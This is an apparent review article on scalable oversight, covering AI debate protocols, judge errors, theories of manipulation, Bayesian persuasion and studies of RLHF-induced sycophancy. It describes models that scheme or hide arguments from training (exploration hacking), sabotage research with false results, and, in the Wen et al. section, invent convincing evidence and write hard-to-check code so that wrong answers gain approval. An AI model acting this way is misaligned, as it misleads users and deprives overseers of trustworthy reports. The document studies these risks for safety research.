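Training may not produce debaters that play well. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which two models learn to be honest and then, with no lies to refute, forget how to refute them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies the other can't refute. Developers can match their strength by using two copies of the same model.

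Unlike the debaters in the PSPACE proof, real debaters have limited computing power, even when they are evenly matched. Barnes and Christiano found this to be a serious problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument.

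Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factors. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't identify it without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater can only guess which interval to dispute, whereas the opponent in the prime-counting debate knew which half to dispute. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, checking one step at random finds the error one time in a thousand.

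Barnes and Christiano don't think a similar example of theirs would defeat debate, because a judge might understand that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. Their physics debates were more troubling. They describe a general recipe in which the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The debater then argues from that claim and repeats the process. Before long, it either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support its conclusion. The honest debater can say only that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct, so the judge sees almost the same exchange in both cases.

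Banning long arguments would exclude much of what experts know. As Barnes and Christiano point out, an expert can have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of something but be unable to write an argument a layperson could check, because the confidence comes from experience. They concluded that people could trust debate only for arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong.

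### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, this can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own route to the answer was short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the critic has to do. In their protocol, a critic called the estimator no longer has to find the false step:

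1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

If the prover correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error. If it gets the direction wrong, it loses. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover says 90 per cent is too low for one subclaim and a human checks it, the prover gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, for an average of zero. To gain on average, it would have to know which subclaim was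 false, and in an obfuscated argument it doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator can hold the average reward down to roughly a fixed amount times the share of answers that are correct. An honest prover can also earn a positive average reward against any estimator, but only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if

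chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ·ε

whenever each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε. A low ρ therefore means that the conclusion can tolerate errors in its parts.

For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the prover concludes that most do. A quarter of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one error would be enough, and ρ would be 50. A proof with q steps, all necessary, has a ρ of q.

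The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise judgements. Their argument is convincing for a review of medical studies but less so for a long proof or a computer program, where a single wrong step can ruin the result. A programmer could, however, add overlapping tests so that no single test is decisive.

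The estimator may also need much more computing power than the prover. The bound in the proof contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few subclaims at each step. The first version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the researchers have since corrected.

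In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler game for the same class of arguments. The critic can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, or it can choose one subclaim to examine. Suppose a prover claims that a majority of 90 papers support a view, and names 60 that do. If there is no majority, at least 15 of those 60 don't support it. A random check then has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these, and ten independent checks would find one at least 94 per cent of the time. In the new game, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does, and the guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average across questions.

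Examining deeper arguments takes more work. If ρ is 4 at each of an argument's three levels, a single run may have only a one in 64 chance of catching the lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that takes questions and returns answers. Further progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

### A safety case built on debate

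Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what else a developer would need to show before relying on such theorems. They imagine a company that uses an AI agent for its own AI research and wants to be sure that the agent won't sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the company resets the centre. The company trains the agent through debate and continues to do so while the agent is in use. To argue that the agent is safe, the company would have to establish four things:

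- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training stops the error rate from rising during use.
- An agent that makes so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Even if training has stopped improving the debaters, that would not be enough to establish the first. A model might avoid certain strong arguments, such as criticisms it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule it out. They also give no evidence for stability.

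The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, which doesn't rule out other kinds of deception. A debate over whether a paper contains false claims might not expose a paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading. An opponent can correct an omission only if it affects the answer to the question under debate, so Buhl and colleagues suggest also debating the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper.

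They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for a system's safety along these lines, though they hope better techniques will change this. They expect getting good judgements from people to be among the hardest parts.

### Judges who err in predictable ways

The theorems assume the judge answers the final subclaim correctly. Occasional random mistakes do little harm, because they average out over many debates. A mistake the judge makes reliably is more dangerous, because debaters are rewarded for finding it. Debaters found such mistakes even in the experiment with handwritten digits. When the classifier was given random pixels, its errors were scattered somewhat randomly, but in the debates the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

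*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw doesn't help if the judge fails to recognize it. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic puzzles that a strong judge model had got wrong. They traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic and found that the losing debater had often identified the flaw. In their later work on debate training, they instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language, but that instruction can't correct a mistake in logic.

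People also make systematic mistakes. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and avoiding questions that people are known to judge badly.

A judge with a low average error rate could still get many debates wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that debaters influence which questions reach the judge. If a judge is wrong about only 1 per cent of ordinary questions, trained debaters might steer most of their disputes into that 1 per cent. The post proposes letting the critic overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions, so that an argument wins only if it would survive that many errors by the judge, wherever they fell.

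The difficulty is deciding which questions the fraction refers to. Researchers could measure how often people err on the questions they normally answer, but that is weak evidence of how often they would err on the questions trained debaters would put to them. For many of those questions, nobody has a correct answer to compare with the judge's.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the theoretical case against trusting the judge. They show that systematic judge errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). This doesn't refute the theorems, which assume a reliable judge, but it limits what they can guarantee when the judge is a person or a language model.

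As a partial remedy, Voudouris and colleagues suggest a diverse jury. If three judges each make independent mistakes 20 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, however many similar judges are added. They also argue that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims debaters could steer towards, not just on average.

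## Can both views be right? The proposed reconciliations

Safety evaluators worry about models that can make falsehoods convincing. On the most pessimistic view, approval training produces such models, because a judge who makes mistakes rewards answers that seem right even when they are wrong. Developers would then be training models in the same ability they later test for as a danger.

There are three main proposals for reconciling the two views. The first is that only manipulation is dangerous, so developers can safely reward rational persuasion. The second is that persuasion is safe when an opponent can answer. The third is that developers could accept persuasiveness to the extent that a model's success depends on being right.

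### How approval could train the hazard

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a version of the pessimistic argument in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She describes three kinds of model that could all perform well in training. A "saint" has the goals its developers want it to have. A "sycophant" seeks short-term approval in ways that aren't good in the long run. A "schemer" performs well to get more opportunities to pursue its own goals later. Judges see a model's answers but not its goals, so they can't tell from high approval which kind it is.

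Cotra's sycophant does more than agree with people, and might, for instance, hide a bug that a reviewer is unlikely to find. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra considers what would happen if developers used human feedback to train one powerful model on many tasks, such as software development, forecasting and writing novels. Cotra concludes that, without specific countermeasures, such training would probably lead to AI takeover.

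A model can learn to mislead a fallible judge only if the judge's mistakes depend on something the model controls, such as how confident it sounds or which evidence it leaves out. If the mistakes were purely random, the model could earn more reward only by getting more answers right. The mistakes of both human and AI judges very likely do depend on such things, so this condition narrows the argument but doesn't refute it.

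It is less clear that a model trained to convince one judge will be good at convincing others. Whatever persuaded the small language model used as the judge in Wang's experiment might not persuade a person. The pessimistic view would be hard to defend if approval training didn't increase the share of wrong answers that people accept, or if the increase disappeared with a different judge.

### Rewarding only rational persuasion

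If developers could distinguish manipulation from other kinds of persuasion, as evaluators try to, they could reward a model for convincing people with facts and reasons and penalize it for convincing them in other ways.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines a manipulative output as one that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's control over their decisions or the quality of those decisions. This definition is useful here because it doesn't refer to the model's intent, which is hard to establish.

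On this account, manipulation always causes process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They therefore claim only that rational persuasion respects the person being persuaded, not that it is harmless.

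El-Sayed and colleagues also require rational persuasion to suit its audience. They consider even a sound argument closer to manipulation in disguise if it uses technical language that the listener can't follow. This is awkward for trainers, who rely on a judge's approval partly for tasks so hard that the judge may be unable to follow a correct argument.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing someone's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. Noggle himself argues that a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake. A trick gives them a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear, while pressure leads them to act against their better judgement. A judge rating answers usually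 loses nothing by rejecting one, so trickery is probably a greater worry than pressure in approval training.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is. Openly making someone feel guilty doesn't count as successful manipulation, because people can allow for an influence they know about.

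Every theory of manipulation has difficulty classifying true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon says 90 per cent of patients survive than when the surgeon says 10 per cent die. The statements are equivalent, and philosophers have not agreed on whether choosing the more appealing one is manipulative. Noggle's survey notes that even a purely informational label might manipulate people through which facts it includes. Shlomo Cohen, one of the philosophers it discusses, argues that there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence.

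A developer who wants to penalize manipulation has to draw a boundary anyway. Wei and colleagues did so in their courtroom experiments. They listed 42 persuasion strategies, classed 11 of them as misaligned, and had a language model check each conversation for those 11. In one version of the training, the prosecutor's reward was

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3·n,

where μ₃ − μ₀ is the juror's change in belief, as before, and n is the number of misaligned strategies the checker found. (The formula omits the small formatting bonus.)

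Whether a technique counts as aligned depends on where the boundary is drawn. Wei and colleagues class anchoring, which makes an early figure or claim the reference point for later judgements, as an aligned strategy. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as a cognitive bias that a model could use to steer decisions. They also count cherry-picking true information as a mechanism of persuasion, but Wei and colleagues' list of 11 strategies has no separate entry for it.

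Raters' approval is not a reliable way to identify manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many manipulative tactics work without people being consciously aware of them, so raters may miss them or even prefer answers that use them, as with flattery. They suggest training separate classifiers to detect manipulation and using their output as part of the reward. Google's Jigsaw unit has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. All three are fairly easy to spot in a text, but a classifier given only the text can't directly detect what a model has left out.

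### A prosecutor who never lies

Even a perfect ban on manipulation might not be enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who tells the truth to a rational judge and still gets innocent people convicted.

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result.

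The prosecutor's best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the people it flags are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

| Per 100 defendants | No test | Fully accurate test | Prosecutor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 30 | 60 |
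| Wrongful convictions | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrongful acquittals | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants despite knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty. The judge also knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, and draws the correct conclusion from each result. Nothing is hidden, so Susser and colleagues' definition doesn't apply. The judge also doesn't make the kind of mistake that Noggle's theory requires, because the judge is right to believe that a defendant flagged by the test has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty.

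The trick works because a verdict is all or nothing. Evidence can't change a rational judge's average belief, which is 30 per cent before the test and 30 per cent after it:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

The prosecutor can only decide how to distribute that belief among the defendants. The best plan is to bring as many as possible up to the threshold and leave the rest under no suspicion. If the starting belief is below the threshold, the highest possible conviction rate is therefore the starting belief divided by the threshold, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

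This suggests two precautions for anyone who trains models on verdicts. One is to set a stricter threshold. If the judge convicted only when at least 90 per cent sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and about three of those convicted would be innocent. The other is to base the prosecutor's reward on the judge's stated probability of guilt instead of the verdict. If the judge were rational and started with accurate beliefs, the prosecutor's average reward would then be 0.3 with any test, so the prosecutor would gain nothing by designing a misleading one.

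Both precautions depend on the assumptions of the example. The prosecutor has to commit to a test before seeing its result, and can't distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this assumption strong, but weaker than it looks. The outcome is the same if the prosecutor can withhold results, as long as the judge knows which test was run and can verify any result reported, because a rational judge can treat silence as a bad sign for the prosecution. They also show that a prosecutor who couldn't commit would do no better, so 60 per cent is the upper limit.

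That ceiling protects only a rational judge who knows how the prosecutor selects the evidence. If the judge wrongly believed that the test flagged just 10 per cent of innocent people, the judge would take a flag to mean an 81 per cent chance of guilt, and the prosecutor could get everybody convicted with a test that flagged everybody. A person rating a chatbot's answer is closer to the misinformed judge, because the rater sees what the model included but not what it left out.

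Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned the theory into a training method. A sender model argued for a claim, and a receiver model then took a position on it. The closer that position was to the sender's claim, the higher the sender's reward. After training, a small three-billion-parameter model achieved persuasion gains comparable to those of large models, and the improvement carried over to other types of receivers. This somewhat supports the pessimists' claim that persuasive skill transfers, although all the receivers were language models.

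Cheng and You present this as persuasion through selective disclosure, which doesn't require deception. But their reward depends on the receiver's final position, not on whether the message was true. The sender also knows the truth before it writes, and the receiver doesn't know how the sender decides what to disclose. So neither of the prosecutor's constraints applies, and a trained sender might learn that lying earns more reward than selecting facts.

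A defender of rational persuasion could argue that the judge in the original example loses nothing by listening, because 70 out of 100 verdicts are correct with or without the test. But 30 innocent defendants suffer because they are wrongly convicted. A ban on manipulation would protect a judge's ability to reason, but it wouldn't ensure that the judge had enough information to reason from.

The case for rewarding rational persuasion would be weaker if models that avoided every listed manipulative tactic still left people with more false beliefs, or if a model that lost reward for those tactics switched to others. Counting the tactics can't show whether either happens, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model uses manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict its success.

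### Giving the persuader an opponent

A defence lawyer could undo the prosecutor's work by accurately testing the 60 flagged defendants and clearing the 30 who are innocent. Supporters of debate hope an opposing model will do something similar. El-Sayed and colleagues, including Zachary Kenton, who also worked on the debate experiments, list debate as one possible safeguard against manipulation. They hope AI debaters will flag manipulation too subtle for an unaided person to notice.

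However, a defence lawyer who wants only acquittals has no reason to run an accurate test. The lawyer could reverse the prosecutor's advantage, while telling the judge almost nothing, by proving that one of the 60 flagged defendants is guilty. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty, so the chance of guilt for each falls to 49 per cent and the judge acquits them all. If the trial ended there, the judge would have convicted one person, released 29 guilty ones and reached 71 correct verdicts instead of 70.

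The judge learns much more if the trial continues. The prosecutor could answer with another test on the 59, and the defence could answer that. As long as the judge is unsure about any group of defendants, one side can gain by revealing a little more. If both sides can keep producing honest tests at no cost, they have no reason to stop until the judge knows who is guilty.

In this example, the chance to keep replying protects the judge, and a single reply from an opponent may add very little. Debates between models usually have a fixed number of turns, and a debater may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument however many turns it gets. The judges also may not be rational, in which case an opponent could win with a better trick rather than better evidence.

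It would count against this approach if opponents talked judges out of correct answers about as often as wrong ones, because judges would then be rejecting more answers without getting better at telling which are right. Judges who hear both sides should also do better than judges who hear one side or neither, because otherwise the debate has added nothing. If training debaters to win makes their wrong answers more successful even against a trained opponent, the competition isn't providing the protection its supporters expect.

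Evaluators could also test the model without an opponent, because users hear only one side if developers skip the debate after training. A model could learn to be careful when a critic is present and still become better at convincing people when there is none. The test would compare how many of its wrong answers people accept before and after training. An increase would mean that debate had protected the judge during training but made the model more dangerous when used without an opponent.

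### Making success depend on truth

Developers could also stop classifying tactics and instead check whether a model persuades people only when it is right. Throughout training, they would measure how often people accept the model's claims when those claims are correct (the correct acceptance rate, t) and when they are wrong (the false acceptance rate, f). If t − f fell, they would change the reward. They would welcome a rise in persuasiveness that came from a higher t, but treat one that came from a higher f as a warning.

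Some philosophers define manipulation similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Moti Gorin's view that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Michael Klenk's view that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons to the listener. Klenk is describing a manipulator's attitude, but a plain approval reward has a comparable defect, since an accepted answer gets the same reward whether the model gave the judge a good reason or a bad one.

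The prosecutor shows why t − f isn't enough by itself. The test gives t = 1 and f = 3/7, so t − f is 4/7, or about 0.57. That looks respectable, yet the judge reaches no more correct verdicts than with no test at all. The figure is misleading here because innocent defendants outnumber guilty ones. If a judge would otherwise reject every claim, listening changes the share of correct verdicts by

a·t − (1 − a)·f,

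where a is the share of claims that are true. For the prosecutor's test this is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3/7 = 0. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, the same test would improve the judge's accuracy by 29 percentage points. Developers therefore need to report a alongside t and f, and compare the judge's accuracy with what it would have been without hearing the model.

Cheng and You use a different measure, the mutual information between a message and the truth, given the conversation so far. It is high when a message reveals a lot about the truth and low when the speaker withholds it. Unlike t − f, it doesn't depend on how the listener responds, so in principle it could help distinguish an uninformative speaker from a poor judge. But an informative message can still mislead someone who misreads it, so developers would also need to measure acceptance rates.

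Truth-dependence also leaves out process harm. If a model frightened patients into accepting correct medical advice, t would rise but f would not, so the model would look better on this measure. Most people would still see something wrong with what it did. As Noggle's survey notes, few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A ban on manipulation would catch this model but miss the honest prosecutor, whom a measure of accuracy can catch, so a developer who cares about both kinds of harm would need both checks.

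Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is the loss of autonomy, people's ability to make their own decisions for their own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, objects that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If so, researchers would need experiments to find out whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy, and measuring acceptance rates wouldn't answer the question.

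On many subjects, researchers can't calculate t and f. Whether a government should raise a tax depends partly on values, so no answer key can mark every conclusion as correct or wrong. An evaluator could still check the factual claims in an argument about tax, but a one-sided selection of true claims would get full marks. This approach therefore suits mathematics and medical facts better than the political topics used in much of the research on persuasion.

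Where an answer key does exist, experiments can test this approach. It predicts that a judge that starts out accepting correct answers much more often than wrong ones will keep that advantage (t − f) as the model learns to please it. If t − f falls sharply during training, a high starting value does not guarantee safety. The advantage would also have to hold beyond the conditions of training. If t − f stayed high for the training judge but fell for other people, or stayed high on questions with an answer key but fell on questions that experts could check only later, developers' measurements would miss the decline.

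## Does training on human approval make people accept more wrong answers?

Approval training leaves people misinformed only if three things happen, and few studies test all three. Human raters must sometimes favour wrong answers for reasons that a model can influence. Training must make the model produce more of the answers they wrongly favour. And people who use the trained model must believe more falsehoods or make worse decisions as a result.

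### Do raters prefer agreement to accuracy?

Research on raters' biases has focused on sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Crowdworkers had picked the answer they found more helpful in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

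Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured answers that GPT-4 judged truthful.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a harder test on 266 common misconceptions. They paired a correction of each one with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. To make the endorsements as convincing as possible, they sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the reward model favours false answers, because it may simply have given higher scores to more detailed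 ones. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

People behaved similarly. Five crowdworkers, without internet access, compared each response endorsing a misconception with one that corrected it and gave an explanation. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no opinion to defend. Their mistakes came from being unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, and adding more raters of the same kind might not fix that.

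Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore checked whether raters favour agreement even when the user is wrong. They used Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two models and vote. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers at a time. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

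The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

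In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes Community Alignment well, but not Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's mistaken belief that they behaved well in a quarrel. Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high than when they were low (16.3 points against 7.8), while Anthropic's crowdworkers did the opposite (2.9 against 12.5).

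The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. They also warn that even well-founded ratings can train a model to agree with users who are wrong, because if most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement earns reward.

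### When training amplifies a bias

Training on the choices of raters who sometimes favour sycophancy doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, because the raters reward other qualities too. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimized answers against Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on the crowdworkers' choices. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 samples made an earlier model less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or to go along with a user who attributed a poem to the wrong poet. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem and to praise arguments because the user liked them.

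Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage began, so its earlier training must have contributed. The reward model did little to remove the sycophancy, although it consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to its input.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training amplifies such a bias. They assume that training finds the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. The probability of each answer is then multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and a share p of the original model's answers endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among answers that endorse the belief, and m₀ the average among answers that don't. Training then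 changes the share of endorsements by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Sycophancy increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the original model almost never endorses the belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and training increases sycophancy only slightly unless the reward gap is very large. Raters' mistakes therefore have less effect on a model that is already confident of the facts.

The formula also shows why it isn't enough for raters to prefer corrections on average. Imagine that 20 per cent of a model's answers endorse a false belief. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten endorsements earn 0, but the tenth is so well written that it earns 3. Endorsements earn only 0.3 on average, yet the result depends on how hard training pushes:

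| Strength of training (β) | Answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 58% |

Light training reduces sycophancy because most endorsements score badly, but heavy training increases it by favouring the few that score extremely well. A developer who checked the model only early in training could wrongly conclude that the reward was safe. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling has a similar effect because it puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers.

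Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs, and that this difference in reward predicted whether sycophancy would rise. They tested several models and datasets, and deliberately added biases in some cases. They also derived a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models using an AI judge rather than the human ratings they examined, so their study can't show how much those ratings would change a model's behaviour. In their training runs, unwarranted agreement was about three percentage points higher when the grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down.

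### Testing the trained model on people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured directly whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after it is trained on human approval. They tested small models, with about seven billion parameters, on two kinds of task. In reading comprehension, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Judges could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but had only three minutes. In programming, a model wrote a Python program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

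The 35 reading judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten programming judges were students with Python experience. All of them earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from a model before or after training.

The training reward didn't come from these judges. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one built from people's assessments of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human ratings to build a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so they imitated this by rewarding any program that passed its two easiest benchmark tests.

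| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions the model got wrong.

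Because accuracy hardly changed, the first two rows roughly show which answers gained approval. Accepting another wrong answer raises both approval and errors, while accepting another correct one raises approval and lowers errors. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, out of every hundred answers, judges accepted about 11 more wrong ones and about five fewer correct ones, which left them less accurate than a coin toss.

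The judges' comments suggest how training changed the models' answers. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for its choice. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but the judge could see the mistake in it.

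The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, so they weren't making less effort. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers, then had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

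### What the training code left out

Other researchers later inspected and re-ran the code for these experiments. They found that the reading model had had little chance of learning to answer correctly, because the code cut each story off after 482 tokens during reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 89 per cent of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

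The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In the critics' own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned to justify a fixed choice instead of answering the question.

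The programming experiment had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the model to write dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and a corrected set-up. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the stronger Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. This time reward and accuracy both rose, with accuracy going from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50 per cent.

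To find out which change mattered, the critics shortened the stories again and kept the other improvements. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows that the model needed the full text to improve. But accuracy had fallen as the reward rose when they ran the original code, and now it didn't. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the weaker model or the way the researchers had prompted it.

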